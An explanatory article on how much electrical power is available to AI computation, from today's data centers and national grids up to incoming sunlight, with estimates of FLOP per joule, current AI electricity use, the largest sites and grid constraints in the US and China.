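# Power Available to AI Computation: From Data Centers to Planetary Sunlight

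## How a supply of power becomes an amount of computation

The power available to AI computation is the electricity that people can deliver to the computers that train and run AI systems. Multiplying that power by the amount of arithmetic the computers do per joule of energy gives the most arithmetic they could do each second. The amount per joule depends on the state of technology. Writers on the long-run future of AI often reason this way, starting from one of several tiers of power supply, each much larger than the last: the electricity that data centers (buildings full of computers) draw today, the output of a national grid, the world's electricity, all the energy humanity uses, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The top tier is about three million times the bottom one, so an estimate of how much AI there could ever be depends heavily on the tier its author picks. It also depends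 on how much arithmetic the author expects per joule.

### Energy, power and capacity

Energy is an amount and power is a rate. The unit of energy is the joule, roughly what it takes to lift an apple by a metre. The unit of power is the watt, which is one joule per second. Confusion sets in because statisticians usually report power as energy per year. For electricity they use terawatt-hours (TWh), and for energy of all kinds they often use exajoules (EJ), which are 10^18 joules each. Dividing by the length of the year, 8,760 hours, turns either figure back into watts:

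- 1 TWh a year is 0.114 gigawatts (GW).
- 1 EJ a year is 278 TWh a year, or 31.7 GW.
- 1 terawatt (TW) is 1,000 GW, or 8,760 TWh a year.

That division gives average power. Capacity, the most that a plant can generate or a facility can draw, is normally well above the average. A solar farm with a capacity of 1 GW may average a quarter of that over a year because of nights and clouds. The gap is similar for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated a capacity of about 30 GW from the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025, using each chip's rated power and allowing for the equipment around the chips. But AI-focused data centers used about 155 TWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency figures in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which is an average of less than 18 GW.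 Growth probably explains much of the difference, since many of the chips went into service late in the year or were not yet in service.

In round numbers, as averages, the five tiers are:

| Tier | Average power | Multiple of the data center tier |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers of all kinds | 0.055 TW | 1 |
| The US grid | 0.5 TW | 9 |
| World electricity | 3.3 TW | 60 |
| World primary energy | 18 to 20 TW | about 350 |
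| Incoming sunlight | 173,000 TW | about 3 million |

Some of these numbers depend on where the power is measured. The world generated about 31,800 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 3.6 TW, but losses on the wires and the power plants' own consumption reduce the amount that reaches customers to about 3.3 TW. Primary energy is energy as people first capture or extract it, in coal, oil, gas, uranium, wind, water and sunlight. Most of it never becomes electricity, and much of what goes into power plants is lost as heat. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, estimates that in 2025 the world used about 2.3 units of primary energy for each unit of electricity delivered. At that ratio, the 0.055 TW that data centers drew required about 0.13 TW of primary energy.

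### The formula

Four quantities turn a tier into computation:

**compute rate = power × share given to AI × FLOP per joule ÷ PUE**

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. If power is in watts, the calculation gives FLOP per second. Multiplying that rate by a time in seconds gives the total FLOP, the usual measure of how much computation went into training a model.

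*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to whole civilizations. Its efficiency figures are in operations per joule of electricity, but its calculation for present-day humanity multiplies them by all 20 TW of primary energy. If people generated the extra electricity the way they do now, this would overstate the answer by a factor of about 2.3.

Of the four terms, the share given to AI depends least on physics. Sharma assumes that AI took 5 to 30 percent of the computing power in data centers in 2024. In the agency figures for 2025, AI-focused facilities account for about a third of all data center electricity use. At higher tiers, the share rests on an assumption about how society would divide its power, because the same grid also has to run factories, trains and hospitals.

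Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.3 means the building draws 1.3 watts for every watt its computers receive, with the other 0.3 going to cooling, power conversion and lighting. Operators surveyed for Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) averaged 1.52, while new and very large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower. Because PUE cannot fall below 1, improving the building can free at most about a third of the power an average facility draws.

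PUE measures overhead relative to all the computing equipment, which includes ordinary processors, storage and network switches as well as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most of AI's arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the GPUs account for only about 40 percent of a leading AI data center's power at peak operation. A figure for FLOP per joule from a chip's specification sheet must therefore be divided by about 2.5 to apply to the whole site's power. A figure for the computing equipment as a whole must be divided by the PUE, and a figure measured at the site's electricity meter needs no correction. Sharma's efficiency figure already includes cooling losses, but Sharma also divides it by a PUE of 1.3. This double counting lowers the result by about a quarter, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

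### Why FLOP per joule has no single value

Computers store each number in a fixed quantity of bits (zeros and ones). More bits make the number more exact but the arithmetic more work. Multiplying two numbers digit by digit, as on paper, takes a number of steps that grows with the square of their length, so a 16-bit multiplication needs about sixteen times the work of a 4-bit one. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses this rule to convert between precisions. Scientific simulations generally need 64 bits. Neural networks work with much less exact numbers, and developers now train and run them at 16 bits, 8 bits and sometimes 4.

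The effect is large. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes ratings for a 100-megawatt site filled with its Vera Rubin systems, the generation now in full production. Dividing each rating by the site's power gives:

| Precision | Rated FLOP per second | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.4×10^21 | 1.4×10^13 |
| 8-bit | 7×10^20 | 7×10^12 |
| 16-bit | 1.6×10^20 | 1.6×10^12 |

Going from 16 bits to 4 multiplies the rating by about nine, short of the sixteen that the square rule predicts, presumably because moving a number also takes energy, which falls only in proportion to the number's length. Efficiency is far lower at 64 bits. KAIROS, a French machine that leads the efficiency ranking in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), achieves 73.28 gigaflops per watt on a standard test, or 7.3×10^10 FLOP per joule. NVIDIA's 4-bit figure is nearly 200 times higher, though both are correct.

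Part of that gap also comes from comparing a sustained figure with peak ones. KAIROS's figure is sustained, meaning it is based on the speed the machine reached and the power it drew while running a real program. NVIDIA's are peak figures, based on the speed the hardware would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. NVIDIA also lists the site at 2×10^21 FLOP per second for running 4-bit models, but that rating is "sparse", meaning it even counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

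Real programs fall short of peak because moving data takes much of their time and energy. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, put the energy used by one digital multiply-and-add at 0.1 to 5 picojoules (1 picojoule is 10^-12 joules) in the logic circuits alone. Fetching a single number from memory can take up to hundreds of picojoules.

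### Four anchors for efficiency

Four values of FLOP per joule recur in arguments about AI's energy supply, and the largest is more than ten million times the smallest.

| Anchor | FLOP per joule | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained AI work today | about 10^12 | mostly 8 to 16 bits |
| Rated peak today | about 10^13 | 4 to 8 bits |
| Estimated limit of present chip technology | about 5×10^15 | 4 bits |
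| Landauer-based estimate | about 3×10^19 | 8 bits |

Sharma uses a sustained value of **10^12 operations per joule** for 2026, well below the rated peaks to allow for memory access, network traffic and idle time. Two rough checks support it. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 1.4×10^12 16-bit operations per joule, which the 2.5-fold site overhead cuts to a little under 6×10^11 before accounting for any wasted time. A Vera Rubin site that kept its 8-bit units busy a third of the time would get a bit over 2×10^12. The world's AI hardware is a mixture of old and new, so 10^12 could easily be off by a factor of two or three in either direction.

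*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) takes a peak efficiency of 10^13 operations per joule as the present state of the art, and the 4-bit and 8-bit ratings above support that figure. Starting from 10^13 instead of 10^12 gives ten times as much computation for the same power supply.

Both of today's reference figures will change. The energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, it doubles about every two years and increases tenfold in about seven.

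**The limit of present chip technology.** Nearly all computer chips use CMOS, a way of building circuits from pairs of silicon transistors. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS could become if engineers optimized it only for efficiency. They divided the energy of an operation into the energy to switch transistors and the energy to charge the wires between them. A 4-bit operation takes 30 to 3,000 switches, at 3×10^-20 to 10^-18 joules each. The wiring energy depends on the number, length and capacitance of the wires and on the square of the voltage. At the middle of the ranges, switching and wiring each use around 5×10^-17 joules per operation. Drawing values at random from all the ranges many times gave an average of 4.7×10^15 FLOP per joule at 4 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about five either way. Converted to 16 bits, the average is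 about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. If hardware efficiency improved 40 percent a year, it would close that gap in about 16 years.

The estimate of 5×10^15 FLOP per joule holds only for chips that resemble present ones, with digital logic, separate memory and processor, and circuits that lose their stored charge as heat at every switch. Newer work suggests that it may be too high even for those. Mamaluy and colleagues put the practical minimum for reliable switching at about 4×10^-19 joules, near the high end of the range that Ho and colleagues used, and they count thousands of switches in a digital multiply-and-add. At three thousand switches per operation, that allows about 8×10^14 operations per joule, before counting the energy used by wiring. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a far lower ceiling of 10^13 FLOP per joule, based on a CMOS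 minimum near 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per operation. That cannot be the limit at every precision, since NVIDIA's 4-bit rating for a whole site already works out at about 70 femtojoules. It is close to the 150 femtojoules or so that Ho and colleagues list for a 16-bit operation today. The figure of 5×10^15 is still usable as a round number, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 4×10^15. A more cautious estimate could reasonably use 10^15.

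In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At room temperature this is 2.9×10^-21 joules, so one joule allows at most about 3×10^20 erasures. Davidson and colleagues reason that an 8-bit operation erases eight bits, because it takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, and that intermediate steps erase a few more. They round the total to ten erasures per operation, which gives 3×10^19 FLOP per joule.

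Ten discarded bits per operation is close to the smallest number possible, and an ordinary multiplier circuit discards many more. Reliable switching also takes more energy than the Landauer minimum, because heat randomly flips a switch that runs at that minimum. At Mamaluy and colleagues' floor for reliable switching, ten switches per operation would allow only about 2×10^17 FLOP per joule, more than a hundred times less than 3×10^19. They add that neural networks can absorb some errors and so could run below the floor. Landauer's bound applies only to operations that destroy information, so reversible computing, which can in principle run each step backwards and recover most of its energy, could pass 3×10^19, though nobody has built a practical reversible computer. The Landauer minimum is also proportional to temperature, so a colder computer could do more per joule.

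### A worked example

A data center that draws 1 GW with a PUE of 1.3 supplies 1 GW ÷ 1.3, or about 770 MW, to its computing equipment. If all of that equipment runs AI at 10^12 FLOP per joule, it performs 7.7×10^20 FLOP per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the site performs about 6.6×10^27 FLOP and uses 2.4 TWh of electricity.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the training of a recent leading language model at around 10^26 FLOP, which the site could do in a day and a half. Companies take far longer because their sites are smaller and they also use them to run experiments and serve customers.

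The assumed efficiency of the hardware affects the total computation more than any plausible change to the building. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, the same hundred days yield 6.6×10^28 FLOP, and at the estimated CMOS limit they yield about 3×10^31. Lowering the PUE from 1.3 to 1.1 increases the total by 18 percent.

### Flows, stocks and building speed

The formula treats every tier as a constant number of watts, but power supplies limit computation in different ways, each measured in its own unit.

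Using sunlight does not deplete the supply, but nobody can draw it faster than it arrives. It therefore caps the compute rate, in FLOP per second, for as long as the Sun shines much as it does now.

Coal, gas and uranium are stocks, which limit the total energy available but not the rate of use, since people could use them up in a few decades or stretch them over centuries. One exajoule of electricity from gas is enough for 7.7×10^29 FLOP at 10^12 FLOP per joule and a PUE of 1.3. Most of the 18 to 20 TW of primary energy comes from stocks, and for these the figure in watts measures only the current rate of depletion.

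The remaining limit is construction speed, which restricts how quickly the compute rate can grow. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies, short of grid connections and in a hurry, have turned to their own generators, usually gas-fired. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online this way in 122 days. Chip production also takes time to expand, because a new factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production.

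Epoch AI's model treats the physical limit on compute separately from the cost of expanding it. Usable compute levels off toward a fixed maximum, calculated from CMOS efficiency and 1 percent of the Earth's solar energy. Doubling the pace of expansion more than quadruples the cost of adding compute, at least when expansion is already fast. Growing faster can therefore be too expensive for the model's planner even when compute is far below the physical maximum.

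The output of a national grid, or of all the world's grids, is a limit set by the power plants and lines that people have built so far, and it rises when they build more.

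## The electricity that data centers and AI use now

The electricity that data centers draw today is the lowest tier and the one that changes fastest. The standard estimate comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization that compiles energy statistics. The IEA (2026) estimates that all data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of about 55 GW. That is 17 percent more than in 2024, while the world's total electricity use grew by 3 percent.

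Data centers' 485 TWh is 1.7 percent of the 28,600 TWh of electricity that customers consumed worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The IEA's web page about AI gives 1.5 percent, which is about the share of the larger amount that power plants generated.

### Counting servers instead of reading meters

No authority collects meter readings from all data centers, and their owners disclose little, so analysts estimate total electricity use from the equipment. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) describes the main method, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses for the United States and the IEA has extended to the world. Analysts use commercial data on server shipments to work out how many machines are in service, assume how hard they run, and multiply the resulting electricity use by an assumed PUE to cover cooling and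 other overhead. An error in any assumption carries through to the total, so if servers draw 10 percent less than assumed, the estimate is about 10 percent too high.

The Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the power industry, adds up existing and announced US data center projects, then makes assumptions about how many will be finished and how busy they will be. This helps utilities see where demand might appear, but announced projects use no electricity until they are running.

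Mytton criticizes the once-popular shortcut of estimating AI's electricity use by multiplying the energy of one chatbot query by the number of queries. IEA figures show why. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centers consume. But making a video, or running an agent that works through many steps on its own, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. AI's total electricity use therefore depends on the mix of uses, for which no comprehensive statistics exist.

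Estimates of data center electricity use have a poor record. Mytton's 2022 review of 258 estimates, from 46 publications, found only two reliable sources. Recent figures for the United States agree much more closely. The Berkeley laboratory estimated 176 TWh for 2023. For 2024, the IEA estimated 183 TWh and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated 177 to 192 TWh. The IEA borrowed the laboratory's method, so some of this agreement is weaker evidence that the figures are accurate.

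Gartner (2026), a business research firm, has a somewhat lower world total, 447 TWh for 2025, and forecasts 565 TWh for 2026. It divides the electricity by type of equipment (in TWh):

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional servers | 193 | 195 |
| AI-optimized servers | 95 | 175 |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 | 195 |
| Total | 447 | 565 |

Gartner shares its detailed analysis only with clients, so outsiders cannot trace the 38 TWh difference between its 2025 total and the IEA's to any one assumption. The difference is 8 percent, which is small for figures built this way. Slightly different assumptions about how heavily ordinary servers are used, or how many small server rooms are still running, would be enough to produce it.

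*Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) reports a higher estimate from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, which found that data centers used nearly 2 percent of the world's electricity in 2025. That share implies a total above 500 TWh. Estimates for single countries differ much more. The think tank estimates that US data centers use 256 TWh, or 6 percent of national consumption, while Gartner (2025) estimated 4 percent, or about 175 TWh.

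Gartner also puts data center power demand in 2025 at 104 GW. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) explains that this is a peak capacity. The average is 51 GW, based on 447 TWh over the year. On these numbers the world's data centers run at about half their capacity. According to the IEA, this is partly because operators often start with a larger grid connection than they need and fill the building with servers over time.

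### AI's part of the total

Most data center electricity still goes to computing other than AI, such as websites, company databases and stored files. The IEA's figure of 1.5 percent of world electricity covers all data center computing, but it appears on a page about AI, so readers can easily take it for AI's share. Some publications have made this kind of mistake. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* says the IEA forecasts that AI data centers will use 3 percent of world electricity in 2030, but that forecast is for data centers of every kind, and AI-focused ones account for about half of it.

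For 2025 the error is about threefold. According to the IEA figures quoted earlier, AI-focused data centers used about 155 TWh, or roughly half a percent of the world's electricity, up 50 percent in a year. This figure counts whole buildings, so it includes ordinary servers in AI-focused sites and omits AI servers in mixed ones.

Gartner counts electricity use by type of machine. It puts the 2025 use of AI-optimized servers, which are built around GPUs or similar chips, at 95 TWh, excluding cooling, which it reports separately. If AI servers account for a share of the 159 TWh used by cooling and other infrastructure in proportion to their own electricity use, that adds 52 TWh, for a total of 147 TWh. But AI servers tend to be in newer, larger buildings with less overhead, and with a PUE of 1.3 the total would be 124 TWh.

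AI used roughly 125 to 155 TWh in 2025, an average of 14 to 18 GW. Gartner puts that year's growth in electricity use at 84 percent for AI servers, while the IEA puts it at 50 percent for AI-focused data centers. The rates differ mainly because Gartner starts from a smaller base, about 80 TWh in 2024 with a proportional share of cooling, compared with the 103 TWh implied by the IEA's figures. By either source's figures, AI accounted for nearly three quarters of the 2025 increase in data center electricity use. Gartner puts growth for conventional servers at less than 1 percent.

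Applying the same method to Gartner's forecast of 175 TWh for AI servers in 2026 gives 230 to 265 TWh including overhead, or an average of 26 to 30 GW. AI's electricity use has therefore probably come close to doubling this year.

At 28 GW, with a PUE of 1.3 and the sustained efficiency of 10^12 FLOP per joule, the world's AI hardware performs about 2×10^22 FLOP per second, or 7×10^29 FLOP over the year. This is enough for several thousand training runs of 10^26 FLOP, although companies use much of it for experiments and for serving users. Giving AI all the electricity that data centers now draw would slightly more than double this computation. Data centers' current electricity use is a poor ceiling because it only reflects what operators use now, and AI's power use could grow past it within a few years.

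### Thirty gigawatts and 95 terawatt-hours

Epoch AI's estimate of about 30 GW is for AI power capacity rather than consumption, so it need not contradict the figures above. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), which summarizes Stanford University's annual survey of AI, gives the same estimate as 29.6 GW. Running 30 GW at full capacity for a year would use 263 TWh, almost three times Gartner's 95 TWh. Some reports treat the capacity as consumption. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026), for example, describes AI data centers as "using" 29.6 GW by late 2025. Over a full year, that would be more than half of the IEA's estimate of consumption by all data centers.

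Both figures can be about right, because they measure different things. The 30 GW covers whole sites, since Epoch AI multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to include everything else there. Gartner's 95 TWh covers only servers, and adding their overhead, as above, gives 124 to 147 TWh. That already reduces the ratio between the two figures from nearly three to about two.

Differences in dates explain much of the remaining gap. The 30 GW includes every chip sold from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025, but fewer of those chips were running in January 2025, which lowers the electricity used that year. Ostrovsky reports that data center power requirements have been doubling roughly every year. The IEA's satellite tracking agrees fairly well, showing that the capacity of sites designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months. If total capacity doubled from 15 to 30 GW during 2025,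 it averaged about 22 GW. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, gave a similar likely figure for 2025, 21 GW, in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), though the match may be a coincidence.

A chip also uses no electricity between the day its maker records the sale and the day someone plugs it in. Once running, it seldom draws its full rated power. Epoch AI states that its total is the power the chips would need if all of them ran at full utilization at once. The IEA notes that server load in AI data centers repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second.

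Put together, the adjustments look like this:

| Starting from 30 GW | TWh in 2025 |
|---|---|
| All of it running flat out for the whole year | 263 |
| Average capacity during 2025, if it doubled over the year | 190 |
| Three months' delay between sale and use | 160 |
| Average draw at 80 percent of rated power | 130 |

The result falls within the 124 to 147 TWh range derived from Gartner's figure. However, the three-month delay and the 80 percent average draw are round-number assumptions, and other combinations would fit the range just as well, such as no delay and an average draw of 65 to 78 percent of rated power. The 2.5 multiplier is also uncertain, because Epoch AI took it from a data center filled with one recent NVIDIA system, the GB200 NVL72, and applied it to chips of every age and maker. With a multiplier of 2.2, the same chips would need 26 GW instead of 30.

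Estimates of how much computation AI could do with the hardware already sold should start from 30 GW, while estimates of how much electricity AI took from the grid in 2025 should start from about 15 GW.

### The largest sites

The biggest AI data centers have only just reached a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists these as the three largest in early November 2026:

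| Site | Company | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic and Amazon | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest project on the list, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,260 MW in 2028.

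These are estimates of capacity already in operation, though the sites may not be using all of it. Epoch AI bases them on satellite images, permits and company statements. Where it knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise it estimates power from the visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable. It says about 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's capacity could therefore be between about 740 and 1,450 MW, and the top three sites may rank in a different order.

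The table's figures exclude cooling, which can change the order by itself. To account for cooling at peak load, Epoch AI by default multiplies by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. These defaults give totals of about 1,240 MW for New Carlisle and about 1,320 MW for Colossus 2.

Even so, the three giant sites together could draw only around 3.6 GW including cooling, or about 6 percent of the world's AI capacity if that capacity has doubled again since the end of 2025. Many smaller sites make up the rest.

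### What the estimates miss

The largest gap in the data is for China. The International Data Center Authority puts its data centers at 74.4 TWh in 2025, less than a third of the US figure. Gartner's numbers imply far more. In November 2025, Gartner attributed more than two thirds of the world's data center electricity to the United States and China together. If that held for 2025, the two countries used at least 300 TWh. Subtracting about 175 TWh for the United States leaves roughly 125 TWh or more for China. Epoch AI's list of sites helps little because most of the facilities on it are in the United States, even though the list has a lower size threshold for other countries. Epoch AI's chip count includes chips made by Huawei, but sales do not show where a chip is running.

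The list also includes only sites with roughly 100 MW or more of computing equipment, and it focuses on those that opened in 2024 or later. Smaller sites are hard to find, and Epoch AI warns that together they may use a significant amount of power. The chip count avoids this problem because it does not require finding the buildings. It omits chips from a few small makers, such as Groq and Cerebras, whose sales are probably too low to matter.

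Estimates of AI's electricity use also miss most AI work on ordinary processors. An AI agent calls up databases, runs code and searches files, and much of this happens on conventional servers. Mytton quotes Amazon as seeing "massive" demand for ordinary processors from such work. A count by site, like the IEA's, includes this work only when the servers are in an AI-focused building, and Gartner's figure for AI-optimized servers excludes it. Gartner's figure for all conventional servers is only 2 TWh higher in 2026 than in 2025, so this work either does not yet use very much electricity or has displaced other work.

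Estimates built from utility records can miss the electricity of data centers that run on their own gas turbines, because it may never pass through a utility's meter. Models based on server shipments include it, because they count servers no matter who powers them. Announcements of on-site plants overstate the electricity involved. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) puts the pipeline of on-site gas projects for US data centers at 47 GW, but the IEA found from satellite tracking that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the projects. The IEA also calculates that reliable supply takes 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center demands, so even the full 47 GW would serve only about 28 to 36 GW of demand. Most data centers would still rather connect to the grid, according to the IEA.

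## What a national grid can deliver

Most data centers take their electricity from a national grid, the network of power plants, lines and substations that serves a country. A grid's size can be given as its average power, its peak demand (the most its customers draw in any one hour) or its installed capacity (the combined maximum output of its plants). For the United States these are about 500, 760 and 1,280 GW, so estimates that start from "the US grid" can differ by a factor of two and a half even with the same assumptions about AI.

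### Average, peak and capacity

US power plants generated 4,429 TWh in 2025, an average of 506 GW, according to the Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. Customers bought 4,058 TWh of it, or 463 GW. Power lines lose part of the difference as heat, and some factories and campuses use electricity they generate themselves. Demand in the 48 contiguous states peaked for the year at 759 GW on July 29, a record at the time, as Mey (2025) reported in *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July*. Generating capacity at the end of the year was 1,281 GW.

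Capacity figures vary with the definition. *America's Electricity Generation Capacity* (Tillmann, 2026) gives 1,370 GW for the same date. That is nameplate capacity, the manufacturer's rating, and it includes mothballed plants. The EIA uses the lower output that plants can produce in summer heat.

China's grid is more than twice as large. The official total for electricity consumption in 2025 was 10,400 TWh (gov.cn, 2026), an average of about 1,190 GW, and S&P Global reports that consumption has doubled since 2015. The IEA puts China's net demand lower, at just over 9,500 TWh, or about 1,080 GW. The official total probably includes the electricity that power plants use themselves and the losses on the lines, which would roughly account for the gap of nearly 9 percent. Demand peaked this summer at a record 1,557 GW, about 50 GW above the 2025 peak, according to Mysteel's *China's summer power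 load hits record, coal still reigns despite falling share* (2026). Generating capacity reached 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, according to China Services Info's *China records historic green power shift*.

| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average power | 506 GW | about 1,190 GW |
| Peak demand | 759 GW | about 1,510 GW |
| Installed capacity at year end | 1,281 GW | 3,890 GW |
| Average as a share of capacity | about 40 percent | about 30 percent |

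Average power is below the peak because electricity use varies by hour and is highest on hot evenings. US output averaged 601 GW during a heat wave in the week ending July 4, 2026, compared with just under 500 GW over the preceding year, according to figures from EEI (2026), the trade association of US electric companies.

Capacity exceeds the peak because no plant can run all the time, and some are meant to run only rarely. The EIA measures how much a plant runs by its capacity factor, which is its actual output divided by what it would produce at full power all year. Plants used to cover peaks usually have a factor below 15 percent. The EIA's 2025 shares of generation and capacity imply a factor of over 90 percent for nuclear plants, about 40 percent for gas and about 22 percent for solar farms. Adding solar and wind therefore widens the gap between a country's capacity and its average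 power. In China they now make up nearly half of all capacity, which reached 4,160 GW by the end of October 2026. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that Chinese plants ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power in the first ten months of the year, which is a third of the time and 214 hours less than a year earlier. China's grid has three times the capacity of the American one but 2.3 times the average power.

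Average power is the right basis for a ceiling because it measures the energy that plants actually supply. If AI used all 506 GW of the US average, at a PUE of 1.3 and today's sustained efficiency of 10^12 FLOP per joule, it would perform 3.9×10^23 FLOP per second, nearly 20 times what the world's AI hardware does now. China's grid would allow about 9×10^23 FLOP per second. A tenth of the US average, a more realistic share, would support roughly twice today's worldwide AI computation.

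### Why the spare power is hard to reach

When US electricity demand hit its record in July 2025, the country still had more than 500 GW of unused capacity on paper, but much of it was unavailable. The peak came in the early evening, when solar output is falling. Wind output depends on the weather, and some plants are always down for repair. The EIA's capacity total also includes batteries, which can only return energy that other plants have generated.

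Grid operators also need a reserve margin, which is capacity beyond the highest demand they expect, so that a breakdown does not cause a blackout. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million customers in 13 mid-Atlantic states and is at the center of the US data center boom, needed its reserves on July 2, 2026. According to PJM's account, quoted by S&P Global, some generators tripped offline as demand neared its peak. PJM then called on emergency demand response, in which customers paid in advance cut their use when asked. Demand in July reached about 168 GW, breaking a record set in 2006. A data center that drew on the reserve every evening would leave less of it for breakdowns.

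How close a grid comes to running short of power depends on which plants it has. In July, PJM's prices soared and the grid that serves the Great Plains took emergency measures. Texas broke its demand record that month without either, which Storrow (2026), in *Extreme heat offers sneak peak of grid's data center challenges*, attributes to the state's large supply of solar power and batteries.

Distance also limits what a grid can deliver, because transmission lines can carry only so much power before they overheat or become unstable. The 48 contiguous states run on three separate grids with weak links between them, so spare power in Oregon can't reach a data center in Virginia. China has invested far more in long-distance lines. Its west-to-east transmission project can carry 340 GW (China Services Info), more than a fifth of the country's peak demand. Rural voters in Texas dislike such lines,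 and in July 2026 senior Republicans there asked regulators to reject $33 billion of extra-high-voltage lines across the state, as Webb (2026) reported in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*.

A large new customer also has to apply for a connection, and the operator has to study whether its lines and power plants can handle the load. Webb reports that projects totaling as much as 474 GW were seeking to connect to the main Texas grid. That grid's record demand, set on July 22, is 91.1 GW, according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026). *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* (Storrow, 2026) reports that the utility Dominion Energy has 70 GW of data centers waiting to connect in Virginia. Mark Christie, a former federal energy regulator, said that with another 70 GW on top of this summer's heat wave, "you're nowhere near meeting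 demand."

The queues are poor forecasts, though, because developers apply early, often before they have a tenant or financing, and can apply in several places for one building. Texas officials estimated that as much as 200 GW might qualify for the first batch of connections and that 65 GW, about a seventh of the queue, was the most likely amount to be built by 2032. Even that would raise the state's record demand by 70 percent. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott halted all approvals until the state had audited the applicants.

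The queue of new power plants is just as unreliable. Tillmann counts 495 GW of generating capacity under development in the United States, but only 154 GW has permits or is under construction. Developers canceled nearly 76 GW in 2025, about twice as much as the year before.

The largest power plant in the United States, the Grand Coulee hydroelectric dam in Washington state, has a capacity of about 7 GW. Ostrovsky notes that training one frontier model could take 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. Most large plants have already sold their power under long contracts, so a company could not simply buy the dam's output. When Amazon sought up to 960 MW from a 2.5 GW nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, two utilities objected that the deal would let Amazon avoid its share of the grid's costs, and tried to cap the supply at 300 MW. The latest US plants above 3 GW took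 around five years to build, according to Epoch AI.

A site on the grid can draw on many plants at once, so the region limits how much power it can get. Northern Virginia, the country's largest data center hub, had nearly 300 data centers in 2024 with a combined peak capacity of about 5 GW. Epoch AI expected that to reach about 10 GW by 2030. A 10 GW training run there would need all of that projected capacity.

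### Ways round the limit

The most direct answer is to split the training run across several sites. Each site trains on its own batches of data and exchanges the resulting model updates with the others over fiber-optic cable. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus, according to a 2025 white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute. Connecting the sites does not seem to be the hard part. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that connections of 4 to 20 petabits per second, in line with existing trends, would support runs of 3×10^29 to 2×10^31 FLOP, at least a thousand times the size of a recent frontier run. Ten sites of 1 GW still need as much electricity as one site of 10 GW, but ten different substations supply it.

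Companies can also generate their own power, usually with gas turbines, instead of waiting for a grid connection. This requires extra generators for reliability and pollutes the air nearby. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers which found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighborhoods near xAI's first large data center after the company installed turbines there.

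The third option, flexible demand, would make more use of existing plants. Gas plants ran at about 40 percent of their capacity in 2025. Raising that to 60 percent would supply another 100 GW on average, though it would require more gas and, in some places, more pipelines. The obstacle is the small number of hours each year when nearly every working plant is already running. A data center that cut its draw in those hours could use the idle plants for the rest of the year without adding to peak demand.

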